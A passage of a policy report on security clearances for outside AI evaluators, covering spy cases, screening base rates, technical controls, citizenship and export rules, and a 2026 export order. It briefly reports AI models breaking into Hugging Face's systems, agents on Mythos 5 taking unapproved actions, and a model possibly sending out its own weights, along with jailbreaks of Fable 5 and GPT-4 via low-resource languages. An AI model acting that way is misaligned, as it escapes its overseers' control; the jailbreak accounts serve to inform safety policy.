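If thousands of employees can reach the weights, clearing the evaluators barely reduces the risk of theft. Suppose that one person in 10,000 with access steals the weights each year. The 3,000 employees would then commit about one theft every three years, and the 20 evaluators would commit one every 500 years. Clearances that halved the evaluators' rate would prevent one theft every 1,000 years, while halving the employees' rate would prevent 150 times as many.

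Outside evaluators account for a much larger share of the theft risk once the developer has cut the number of employees with access to 50, RAND's limit for people who work freely with the weights on an isolated network. A developer should therefore reduce its employees' access before it puts much effort into vetting outside evaluators.

The value of $r$ depends mainly on the kind of access. It could be well below one for an evaluator who visits for a month and works through a restricted interface, because she has less opportunity to steal the weights than an engineer who is there all year. If she takes a copy of the weights back to her own organisation, $r$ could be far above ten, because hackers can attack that organisation's servers too. Either value is possible even if she is no less trustworthy than an employee.

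Government contractors provide the closest evidence on whether outsiders are less trustworthy. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences in those years. Contractors made up 21 percent of those who began after 1989, up from 11 percent in the 1980s. But she thinks this probably reflects the government's greater use of contractors, so the rise doesn't show that a contractor is more likely to spy than a civil servant.

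### Spies who held clearances

Of the 209 people, 186 committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, meaning they passed, or tried to pass, protected national security information to a foreign government. Of those 186, 134 (72 percent) held a clearance when they began. The share rises to 88 percent if it includes those who used a former clearance or an accomplice's access.

Even if vetting works, most people who betray secrets will have clearances, because agencies give secrets only to cleared people. Known spies were also very rare. Researchers know of 35 Americans who were spying or trying to in 1985, the peak year, when 4.3 million people held Pentagon clearances. That is about one known spy for every 120,000 clearance holders, although some of the 35 had no clearance and other spies may have escaped notice.

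The timing of the decision to spy is a bigger problem for premise 3. Very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy, according to *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002). Most decide later, when their circumstances change. About a quarter of the 150 spies in this earlier study had gone through a divorce, a death or some other personal upheaval in the months before they decided to spy. An investigator can't detect a motive that an evaluator acquires after the investigation.

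Investigators have also missed at least six Americans who obtained or kept a clearance while spying. Clyde Conrad, an army sergeant who sold war plans to Hungary, began in 1975 and passed a reinvestigation in 1978. He had money he couldn't easily explain and often worked late, alone, in the vault where the army kept its secrets.

Checks can even push someone towards the crime they are meant to prevent. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer who worked on stealth aircraft, had fallen into debt after his marriage failed. His five-yearly reinvestigation was approaching, and he feared losing his clearance and then his job. In 1984 he tried to sell secrets to the Soviet Union to pay off the debts, and the FBI caught him. A regime for evaluators should make it safe to admit to money trouble early, for instance by moving the person to work that doesn't involve weights until the debt is under control.

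Financial checks don't help catch spies who aren't motivated by money. Of the spies who began after 1989, 68 percent received no payment. A recruiter who played on a model evaluator's worries about AI might also be able to get weights from her without paying.

### Ames, Snowden and Teixeira

In 1985, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling the Soviet Union the names of its citizens who secretly worked for the United States. He passed two polygraph tests before the FBI arrested him in 1994. While on a government salary, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar. Continuous vetting would have been much more likely to catch Ames than to catch most other spies, because he left a financial trail. But colleagues had noticed his spending years before his arrest, and an automated alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it quickly.

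Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of documents about surveillance in 2013. He objected to the surveillance itself, a motive that a search for debts, arrests or foreign relatives would be unlikely to uncover. As an administrator he could copy documents he had no need to read, because the agency had failed to enforce need to know on its own computers. The NSA afterwards required two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers, and monitored all its staff for unusual behaviour. An evaluator who believed that a developer was hiding a danger might reason as Snowden did, though she would have more reason to take the test results than the weights.

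Jack Teixeira, who shared secret documents in an online chat group, maintained computer networks for the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. The government gave him a Top Secret clearance although his school had once suspended him for remarks about weapons. In September 2022 a supervisor learned that he was taking notes on intelligence, and his superiors told him to stop looking at material he didn't need. They left his access in place, and he kept posting secrets until 2023, apparently to impress his friends. Better vetting might have kept him out, but his unit could also have stopped him by removing his access when it learned about the notes.

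### Few spies and many false alarms

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explained the difficulty of screening for rare threats in a 2003 review of the polygraph. They imagined 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten, it would also fail about 16 percent of the 9,990 honest employees, even on generous assumptions about its accuracy. The chance that someone who fails is a spy would be

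$$\frac{0.8 \times 10}{0.8 \times 10 + 0.16 \times 9{,}990} \approx \frac{8}{1{,}606} \approx 0.5\%.$$

The agency would have to investigate about 200 innocent people for each spy it caught. With a more lenient setting, only about 40 honest employees would fail, but the agency would miss eight of the ten spies.

If 20 evaluators from a population with the same proportion of spies took the same test, about three honest people would fail. The group would have only a 1 in 50 chance of containing a spy. At the 1985 rate of known spying, the test would produce roughly 24,000 false alarms for each spy it caught.

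Nobody knows the error rates of background investigations, so these figures only illustrate the problem. An investigation draws on far more evidence than a polygraph, and an investigator can follow up a suspicion before anyone loses a job. But it has the same basic difficulty, because most of the warning signs it looks for are common. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 percent of the spies they studied had at least one behaviour or circumstance that the adjudicative guidelines treat as a concern, such as debt, drug use or foreign ties. They warn that these can't predict espionage by themselves, since many honest clearance holders have them too.

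The result changes if there is specific reason to expect a spy. If an agency knew that one of the 20 was a foreign agent, an evaluator who failed the test would have about a one in five chance of being that agent. A counterintelligence warning that a state is targeting a particular group may therefore be more useful to a developer than 20 completed questionnaires.

### Successes that nobody can count

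Defenders of clearances can fairly object that this evidence consists almost entirely of cases where clearances failed. Someone with a secret to hide may never apply. An agency that notices an employee's suspicious contact may quietly move the employee to other work instead of seeking a trial. Herbig and Wiskoff used only public sources and acknowledge that classified records contain more cases.

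Vetting can also limit damage without uncovering the crime. David Boone, an army codebreaker, volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1988. Investigators noticed his debts during a reinvestigation in 1990 and revoked his access to secrets, and he left the army the next year. Nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998. Reports from co-workers have led to other arrests. Research from 1991 found that military programmes that kept checking people after clearance were moderately effective. Continuous vetting automates part of this checking, but there is little public evidence of how many spies it has caught.

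The attention to foreign ties also has some support. Naturalised citizens made up 17 percent of the 150 spies, more than four times their share of the American population in 2000. Foreign intelligence services had recruited about two-fifths of the spies with foreign attachments, but only 6 percent of the others. Yet the absolute risk can still be tiny. The Cato Institute puts the annual chance that a foreign-born person in the United States commits an espionage-related crime and gets caught at about 1 in 2.2 million. Most of those people have no secrets to steal, so the rate among evaluators with access to weights could be considerably higher.

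Government help seems most valuable against professional recruiters. Many people who volunteered to spy offered their secrets to an undercover FBI agent or gave themselves away on the first attempt. But of the Americans in the 2002 study whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited, all but one passed information. Counterintelligence files, which only the government has, might name the recruiter.

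Known spying fell after 1985, and the Pentagon cut the number of clearances to 2.1 million by 2000. Giving fewer people access may have reduced the number of spies, but the Soviet Union had also collapsed, so it is hard to credit either the cuts or the vetting for the decline. The government could provide better evidence by publishing, without names, how many people lose access each year because of suspected espionage, and whether an automated alert, a colleague or a counterintelligence tip first raised the suspicion.

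### Controls that don't depend on character

Some cheaper measures work even if someone has misjudged an evaluator. The table gives a rough assessment of each, based on the cases above.

| Measure | What it would probably stop or catch | What it would probably miss | Does it exclude honest evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance with continuous vetting | Someone with unexplained wealth, like Ames, or with known links to a foreign service | Someone with a clean record who changes her mind later, like Snowden | Yes, some |
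| Two-person rule | One person who misuses broad privileges, like Snowden | Two people who conspire | No |
| Cap on outgoing data | Anyone trying to copy the full weights | Small secrets, such as Ding's documents | No |
| Logs that someone reviews promptly | Unusual browsing or copying, like Teixeira's or Ding's | Someone who memorises a secret during normal work | No |

For weights, the cap on outgoing data is the hardest of these measures to replace with vetting. RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent. But Ding's 2,000 pages would fill less than 10 MB as plain text, so they could have left in a single day under the 27 MB limit calculated earlier for a whole enclave. Vetting therefore still matters for protecting technical ideas.

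A two-person rule fails if the two people collude. In Herbig and Wiskoff's study, 43 percent of the spies worked in a pair or a larger group, and many of them recruited a friend or relative. The developer should therefore choose the second person on an operation involving weights, rather than let two evaluators from the same small nonprofit work together.

Logs deter theft only if evaluators know that somebody reads them. They are useless against an administrator who can delete them, so the developer should store a copy where the people being monitored can't alter it. The staff who set the data limits and maintain the logs, nearly always the developer's own employees, need stricter vetting than almost anyone else because they could switch off the other protections.

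Caps and code reviews slow every evaluation, whereas a clearance delays the evaluator mainly at the start. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for the few evaluators who need to do things that the technical controls would prevent. For an evaluator who only sends prompts, or who trains probes inside a restricted enclave, a clearance adds little protection for the weights. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also seem to favour technical protection. They ranked secure computing hardware fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, both ahead of vetting.

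### Thefts that involve no evaluator

Even a perfect clearance system would leave several ways to steal the weights. A hacker who breaks into the developer's network from abroad needs no help from an evaluator. Herbig suggested in 2017 that governments' ability to steal secrets directly over computer networks threatened to make spies obsolete. A hacker can also use a cleared evaluator's stolen password, which would give him her access and make him look like a user with a good record.

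Customers can copy part of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, someone trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model this way from o1, according to AI Frontiers. Researchers have also extracted entire parts of one of OpenAI's models using only queries. Clearing 20 evaluators would not restrict the much larger number of people who pay to use the same model.

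The model itself may also break the rules. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without help from a dishonest evaluator. If a model tried to send its own weights to an outside server, a cap on outgoing data would slow the transfer as much as it would for a human thief, but staff clearances would make no difference.

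## Who would be shut out: foreign nationals, academics and critics

Requiring clearances for outside evaluators would prevent only some thefts, and it would exclude five of the example evaluator's twelve staff before anyone had checked their records. It would also deter academics, who have to publish, and give the government power over its critics.

### The citizenship rule and its exceptions

Only US citizens can hold an American security clearance. The rule comes from Executive Order 12968 of 1995, and it excludes even permanent residents who have lived in the country for decades.

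The main exception is the Limited Access Authorization. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, an agency can grant one to a foreigner who has a rare skill or expertise that it urgently needs, but generally has to show that no clearance holder is available. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* sets out the limits. The authorization allows access only up to Secret, although the applicant undergoes the investigation normally used for Top Secret. It covers one programme or project and expires when that work ends. If the holder sees classified information outside that work, officials treat it as a security breach.

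Someone who can train probes on a frontier model would probably meet the rare-skill requirement. The bigger obstacle is that the government official responsible for the contract has to endorse the application, and an evaluator hired by a private developer has no such official. Access is also capped at Secret, which would rule the person out if the government required Top Secret for unrestricted access to weights.

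An ally's clearance doesn't carry over automatically either. A citizen of a NATO country who works for a cleared American company can see NATO secrets if their own government confirms their clearance, but only for a named NATO contract. The United States has security agreements with many allies on how each side will protect the other's secrets, but under the federal rule that CustomsMobile reproduces, these agreements don't commit either government to share anything. The three allied nationals in the example would therefore be in much the same position as their two Chinese colleagues.

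A developer that ran its own vetting could accept a British or Canadian clearance as evidence of trustworthiness. It might break the law if it copied the citizenship rule for its staff, because federal immigration law generally bars employers from favoring citizens over permanent residents and refugees when hiring, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

### What the workforce figures count

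Estimates of how much American AI research depends on foreigners vary because they count different groups. The figures in the table come from a Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), and from Just Security, which cites the research groups Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and MacroPolo.

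| Share | Whom it counts | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% | Leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad, as of July 2023 | CSET |
| 38% | Researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences and took their first degree in China | MacroPolo |
| 60% | Computer scientists and mathematicians in the United States with doctorates who were born abroad | National Science Foundation, 2024 |
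| 60% | Computer science doctorates that go to international students | Senator Martin Heinrich |

None of these figures measures the share of researchers whom the citizenship rule would exclude. The 70 percent includes naturalized Americans, and perhaps Americans who studied abroad, all of whom can hold a clearance. The MacroPolo figure also needs some caution, because the edition on the 2022 NeurIPS conference gave the same 38 percent for a different group, top researchers working at American institutions.

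The figure for doctorates is probably the best guide to the next generation of evaluators, since international students are not yet citizens. Some will naturalise, but that usually requires five years as a permanent resident, on top of the time it takes to become one.

### Deemed exports

Permanent residents can't hold a clearance, but export law doesn't treat them as foreign persons. A foreign person is broadly someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. If someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

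Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, while letting them prompt a model probably isn't, because a user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. An evaluator with black-box access would therefore face less legal risk than one who can inspect the weights. But the rule applies only to technology that the government controls. The Biden administration created a control category for the weights of advanced models, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

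Just Security warns that even if a model's weights aren't controlled, its answers in a test of biological or cyber capabilities could release controlled information to whoever runs the test. The developer might then need a licence for each foreign person on the team, and officials would assess each person's CV for the risk of diversion. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable one covers Chinese nationals. If an answer counts as military technical data, official policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

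The two Chinese nationals at the example evaluator might therefore have to stay away from the pathogen questions. They could still fine-tune the model on harmless biology or write the code for the probes. The team would lose some of the pair's work under export law, but all of it under the citizenship rule.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar every foreign person from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on 9 June. They were built on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners who defend computer systems.

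Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

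The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or releasing it to a foreign person. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, and he threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

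Anthropic thought the bypass was minor, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which his department had never used, and on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries. The military intelligence rule can hardly justify a ban on Canadians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote access to software as outside its export rules. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

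Three days later Lutnick partly relented. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of organisations and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised government testers expanded early access to some future models. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the export-control office later told a House committee that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and didn't need one.

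Nationality was a very crude test. The original order treated a tester at the UK AI Security Institute the same as a Russian military intelligence officer. The exemption depended on the employer, so a Chinese national at a listed organisation could use Mythos 5 while a Briton at an unlisted one couldn't. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undermined global safety.

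The episode is a poor test of clearances, though. The order mainly affected people who prompt a commercial product, and Anthropic counted hundreds of millions of them. A developer can't check that many passports overnight, but it can check twelve people's before an evaluation starts. Officials also didn't investigate anyone, whereas a clearance system would assess people one by one, at least those it allows to apply.

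The order shows how quickly a government can interrupt an evaluation. It lasted 18 days, long enough to take up more than half of a 20-business-day test. Prior vetting by Anthropic or an allied government would not have exempted a foreign evaluator from the original letter.

Allied evaluators have since lost access in at least one other case. In September the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic's reason is unconfirmed, and the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so this may not be a general policy. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more such exclusions. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, he calls any British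 strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The AI Security Institute had recently published findings that agents running on Mythos 5 took actions nobody had approved, and such findings could be missed if all evaluators were American.

### The case for exclusion

The best argument for excluding some foreign nationals is that a government can coerce an honest person. Witnesses made this argument at the February 2025 Senate hearing on foreign scientists at the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories.

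Chinese law allows the state to compel its citizens to hand over information, whoever owns it. Anna Puglisi, formerly the top American counterintelligence officer for East Asia, testified that China also intimidates its critics and puts scientists abroad in an impossible position. A background check can establish that a researcher has never stolen anything and doesn't want to, but not what she would do if officials pressured her through her family.

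Puglisi added that existing safeguards mainly target intelligence officers, military uses and illegal acts. China also collects technology through scientists, students and businesspeople, many of whom would have nothing suspicious in their files. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the laboratories' science in the first Trump administration, described a Chinese national who used a job at one laboratory to join an important quantum project at another federal agency. Dabbar's department had to warn that agency afterwards.

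Senator Tom Cotton said the laboratories had received 40,000 foreign visitors in a year, about 8,000 of them Chinese or Russian. He favoured a bill that would have barred nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the laboratories unless the energy secretary granted a waiver. The Senate Intelligence Committee had approved it 17 to 0, but it didn't become law.

The 8,000 people had an opportunity to steal secrets, but nobody at the hearing said how many did. Some of the evidence is secret, and Heinrich complained that he couldn't properly answer parts of the testimony in public. He also pointed out that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who came from countries that America fought in the Second World War, had worked on the Manhattan Project.

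A foreign state can coerce people through their family and property as much as through their citizenship. A US citizen with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese national whose whole family lives in California. Citizenship still matters, because a Chinese national has a legal duty to the Chinese state and may one day have to go back, but it is only one sign of vulnerability among several.

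Even Cotton's proposal is much narrower than the clearance rule. He said he wasn't talking about naturalised citizens or permanent residents, and the bill didn't apply to citizens of allied countries. At the example evaluator, the clearance rule excludes five people. The bill would exclude at most two, and the developer could ask for a waiver for either of them. The evidence on coercion supports something like the bill for people who can copy weights, but it gives no reason to exclude citizens of allies such as Denmark.

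### Universities and secret research

Many academics at American universities couldn't take part in a classified evaluation on campus, even if they were citizens. Stanford adopted its rule against secret research after students protested against military work in the late 1960s. The rule also covers projects that depend so heavily on confidential data that a team member without access couldn't participate fully in the important intellectual work. A study of a developer's weights closely fits that description, even if the government classifies nothing. An MIT faculty committee recommended in 2002 that classified research stay off campus and that no student's thesis require a clearance.

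These rules apply to university projects, so a professor could still work for an evaluator privately. Universities commonly allow about a day a week of outside consulting, or four days in a 20-business-day evaluation. She could do more in the summer or on leave, if the developer's release schedule fit.

Federal policy also favours openness. In 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the products of such research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires controlling federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it. Otherwise, the government should not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work unless a statute provides for the restriction.

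The directive gives nobody a right to see a company's proprietary weights. But it was meant to prevent officials from creating a grey area around university science, in which material is unclassified yet still restricted. A clearance-like regime for private weights could create one. The regime would conflict least with the directive if it protected the weights but let researchers publish what they learned, apart from dangerous instructions.

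Students have the most to lose, because a doctoral thesis has to be something other people can read and examine. If a doctoral student spends a year studying a model and the important results go into a secret annex, she may have too little left to submit. A postdoctoral researcher who waited the average time for a contractor's Top Secret clearance would use up a third of a two-year contract before joining an evaluation that lasts a month.

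Her supervisor couldn't easily solve this by getting the whole group cleared early. Under the federal rule in the eCFR, a contractor may request clearances only for the minimum number of people it needs, and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". It also can't request them for anyone except its own employees and consultants. These limits make sense when every investigation costs public money, but they are a poor fit for research groups, whose members change every year and who don't know when the next model will arrive.

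### The JASON group

Some academics have combined university careers with secret work for decades. JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly university professors, who have advised the American government since 1960. They hold clearances, meet for several weeks each summer and write reports, many of them classified, on technical questions. A nonprofit handles the group's contracts, and for most of JASON's history that nonprofit was MITRE.

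JASON has kept its independence largely because it picks its own members. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, pressed it to accept three people DARPA had chosen. JASON refused, and DARPA ended its funding. Another Pentagon office soon took over the funding. The members could refuse because they had university salaries and several agencies wanted their advice.

Scientists working with JASON have told their sponsors things they may not have wanted to hear. In 1966, four of them studied whether tactical nuclear weapons would help the United States in the Vietnam War, and concluded that they wouldn't. In 2006, JASON reviewed evidence that the plutonium cores of most American nuclear weapons would last at least a century, which weakened the case for quickly building a large factory to replace them. The government released a summary of the 2006 study within weeks, but the 1966 study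 stayed secret until the early 2000s.

AI evaluators could borrow much from JASON. A standing group of professors with clearances could be ready when a model arrived. If its members chose their successors, neither a developer nor an agency could fill it with friends. Several developers and agencies should share the cost, so that no single sponsor could close it. The Pentagon tried to end JASON's main contract again in 2019, and the group survived because the agency responsible for nuclear weapons stepped in.

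JASON is a weaker precedent for running experiments. Its members mostly study documents and question experts, whereas an evaluator may need weeks of programming to get one probe working. In a university group, graduate students and postdocs do much of that programming, and JASON has no way to include them. It also requires clearances, so it would not give foreign nationals access.

In 2019, JASON studied foreign influence on American research for the National Science Foundation. Its members had access to classified evidence as well as public cases. They found problems, especially researchers who hid foreign commitments, but thought the scale was poorly defined. They recommended that the government reaffirm NSDD-189 and that universities treat failure to disclose foreign ties as a breach of research integrity.

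### Critics who need a clearance

A government that grants clearances can also take them away from its critics. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Christopher Krebs, who had led the federal cybersecurity agency. Trump had dismissed him in 2020 after Krebs defended the security of that year's election. The order also suspended, pending a review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne.

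Krebs resigned a week later to contest the order. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. An evaluation organization with twelve staff would be much more vulnerable if all its work required clearances. If one of its researchers offended the president, the government could stop that work by suspending her clearance and those of her colleagues.

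Trump did much the same to law firms that had represented his opponents or employed people he disliked. Between March and April 2025 he issued orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders directed agencies to suspend clearances held by the firms' staff and restrict their access to government buildings, and they threatened the contracts of the firms' clients. All four firms sued. By the end of June four federal judges in Washington had ruled the orders unconstitutional, and the government appealed.

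Under *Egan*, courts normally do not review the merits of a clearance decision. But in the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell found that she could rule on a blanket suspension without second-guessing a judgement about any individual. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, won a similar ruling after Trump ordered his clearance revoked in March 2025. Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation that December, but left agencies free to act against Zaid through their normal procedures for reasons unconnected to the president's order.

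These rulings would help an evaluator if the president announced that he was punishing her. They would help much less against a quiet review of her foreign contacts, since *Egan* protects individual assessments from court review. Zaid waited nine months for his ruling, and in that time an evaluator could miss the chance to evaluate several models.

The threat also worked on law firms that never went to court. Nine large firms made agreements with Trump that promised a total of roughly $940 million in free legal work, even though every judge who ruled on the orders that spring found them unlawful. A small evaluator has less money and depends more on the government's goodwill, so it would probably give in sooner.

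AI companies already have reason to worry about retaliation. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic tried to bar the Pentagon from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment, but noted that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly. The government has an arguable security reason for the order, and outsiders can't tell how much the dispute contributed to it.

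Developers can also exclude critics, simply by not inviting them back. A government clearance could protect critics if every developer had to accept it. For that to work, an independent body would have to make the decisions and hear appeals within days, and the law would have to bar it from considering what someone had published, except for leaks of protected material.

### What a smaller pool would miss

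Suppose that each evaluator has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ evaluators finds it is

$$1 - 0.9^{n}.$$

For all twelve people at the example evaluator, that is 72 percent. For the seven citizens it is 52 percent, and it falls to 41 percent if the government also refuses the cannabis user and the man with parents abroad. The 10 percent is invented, but the calculation shows that losing a few people can lower a small team's chances a lot.

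It is generous to assume that the evaluators' findings are independent. If they all miss the same things, twelve of them do no better than one, and the chance stays at 10 percent. A vetting system that selects people with similar backgrounds would therefore do more damage than the loss of evaluators alone, though it could do less if the people it excludes think just like those who remain.

Nobody seems to have compared what cleared and uncleared evaluators find in AI models, so the evidence comes from related work. In *The Evaluator Effect* (2001), Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies in which several people looked for usability problems in the same computer system. On average, two evaluators agreed on 5 to 65 percent of the problems, depending on the study. Research on bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, has found that a researcher who keeps working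 on one product soon finds fewer new bugs, while newcomers find others. Both findings support using more evaluators, but neither body of research tested whether evaluators' nationality or politics affects what they find.

The June episode shows that an additional group of testers can find flaws in a frontier model's safeguards that others have missed. Before Fable 5's release, the American government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon still found a new bypass within days. Anthropic considered it minor, and the Amazon team may well have had much the same training as the earlier testers.

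Language is more directly tied to a researcher's background. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach, researchers at Brown University, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79 percent of the requests in at least one of these languages, and to less than 1 percent in English. The result supports testing in many languages, but the researchers used Google Translate, so a team of Americans could have done the same once someone had the idea. Native speakers are more useful for judging whether an answer in their language is subtly wrong or persuasive.

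People who distrust the government, or who refuse to promise lifelong secrecy, will often not apply for a clearance. A cleared team would therefore include fewer people inclined to suspect that an agency or developer is playing down a danger. Even if the remaining evaluators were honest, they could give the agency or developer the benefit of the doubt too often when a result is ambiguous.

Excluding uncleared researchers would mainly affect tests that require the weights, since these researchers can still attack a released model through its public interface. But evaluators are also hardest to replace on those tests. If only twenty people can examine a model's internals before release, nobody outside the group can check whether they have all overlooked the same thing.

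## Partial versions that match the checks to the access

The citizenship and sponsorship rules exist to protect state secrets, and together they exclude all twelve of the example evaluator's staff. A developer guarding its own weights can drop these rules and keep other parts of the regime.

### Contacts instead of nationality

Chip makers, defence contractors and universities have for decades employed foreigners in workplaces with export-controlled technology. They use technology control plans to set out who may see what and under what conditions. Cleared companies with foreign owners must adopt similar plans. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

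Just Security proposes that AI developers write such plans and screen people by their contacts and conduct. The proposal is based on section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting military technology. Under that section, nationality alone doesn't bar someone from technical data about weapons. Their employer can rely on a clearance from the host government, or screen them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel to those countries, continuing dealings with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

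The checks would become stricter as access increased. For most staff, the developer would only confirm their immigration status and search government lists of restricted people for their names. Anyone who queries unreleased models, or tests them for biological or cyber dangers, would also go through the contacts review. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire. The developer would judge them under an adapted version of SEAD 4 and keep checking them.

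The developer would also log every prompt and answer. In other settings, recording who opened which file may be enough, but a model can generate controlled information that nobody had stored. The drawback for evaluators is that the developer can see every test question in the log. An independent body could hold the logs and open them only after an incident.

A contacts review comes closer to measuring the risk of coercion than a citizenship rule does. But almost every Chinese researcher who phones home has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, so applying the test mechanically would still exclude most Chinese nationals. Reviewers need to ask who the contacts are and what they could demand of the researcher, which a private company can't easily find out without the government help that NSPM-11 offers.

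Section 126.18 also has a narrower legal effect than the proposal might suggest, because it exempts only foreign companies that receive American military technology and employ people of other nationalities. An American developer can copy the test, but an employee who passes may still need an export licence, and must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Just Security suggests excluding Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not from the model altogether.

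### A reserve cleared in advance

Experts in the reserve proposed by the Institute for Law & AI would still need government clearances, but would get them before their help was needed. Members would train together regularly and have pay and job protection like those of military reservists. In a crisis, they would become special government employees, a status for people who serve for short periods. The institute suggests that the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could host the reserve.

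The reserve would save a lot of time, since even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. It would also cost less than permanently employing hundreds of specialists at salaries competitive with the industry's.

The institute designed the reserve for emergencies, such as the theft of a model's weights, but evaluations are routine. If four developers each released several models a year, the government might call up the same experts almost continuously, and their employers would object. Rotating duty among parts of the reserve each quarter would help.

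Conflict-of-interest rules would deter some recruits. Many AI experts own shares or options in developers and might have to sell them to serve for only a few weeks. The institute treats this mainly as an obstacle to hiring, but the rules are useful for evaluators, because someone who owns shares in a developer shouldn't judge its model or a rival's.

The reserve would not help the five members of the example team who aren't citizens. The others would work for the government during the test, so officials would control what they could publish.

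### Testing inside a software enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. It can also issue a certificate showing which program it ran. It is different from the SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves, which are physical areas.

Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a trial by the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. It went as follows:

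1. Anthropic supplied a model. The institute supplied a set of biology questions with answers, and the code for running the test.
2. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions. Both sides had to approve the code.
3. The model and the questions went into the enclave, where neither side could read the other's material.
4. The enclave ran the test and produced certificates proving that it had run only the approved code.

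Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours. But it used GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and both the model and the questions were public, so nobody risked revealing a secret. A frontier model is hundreds of times larger and runs on many chips at once.

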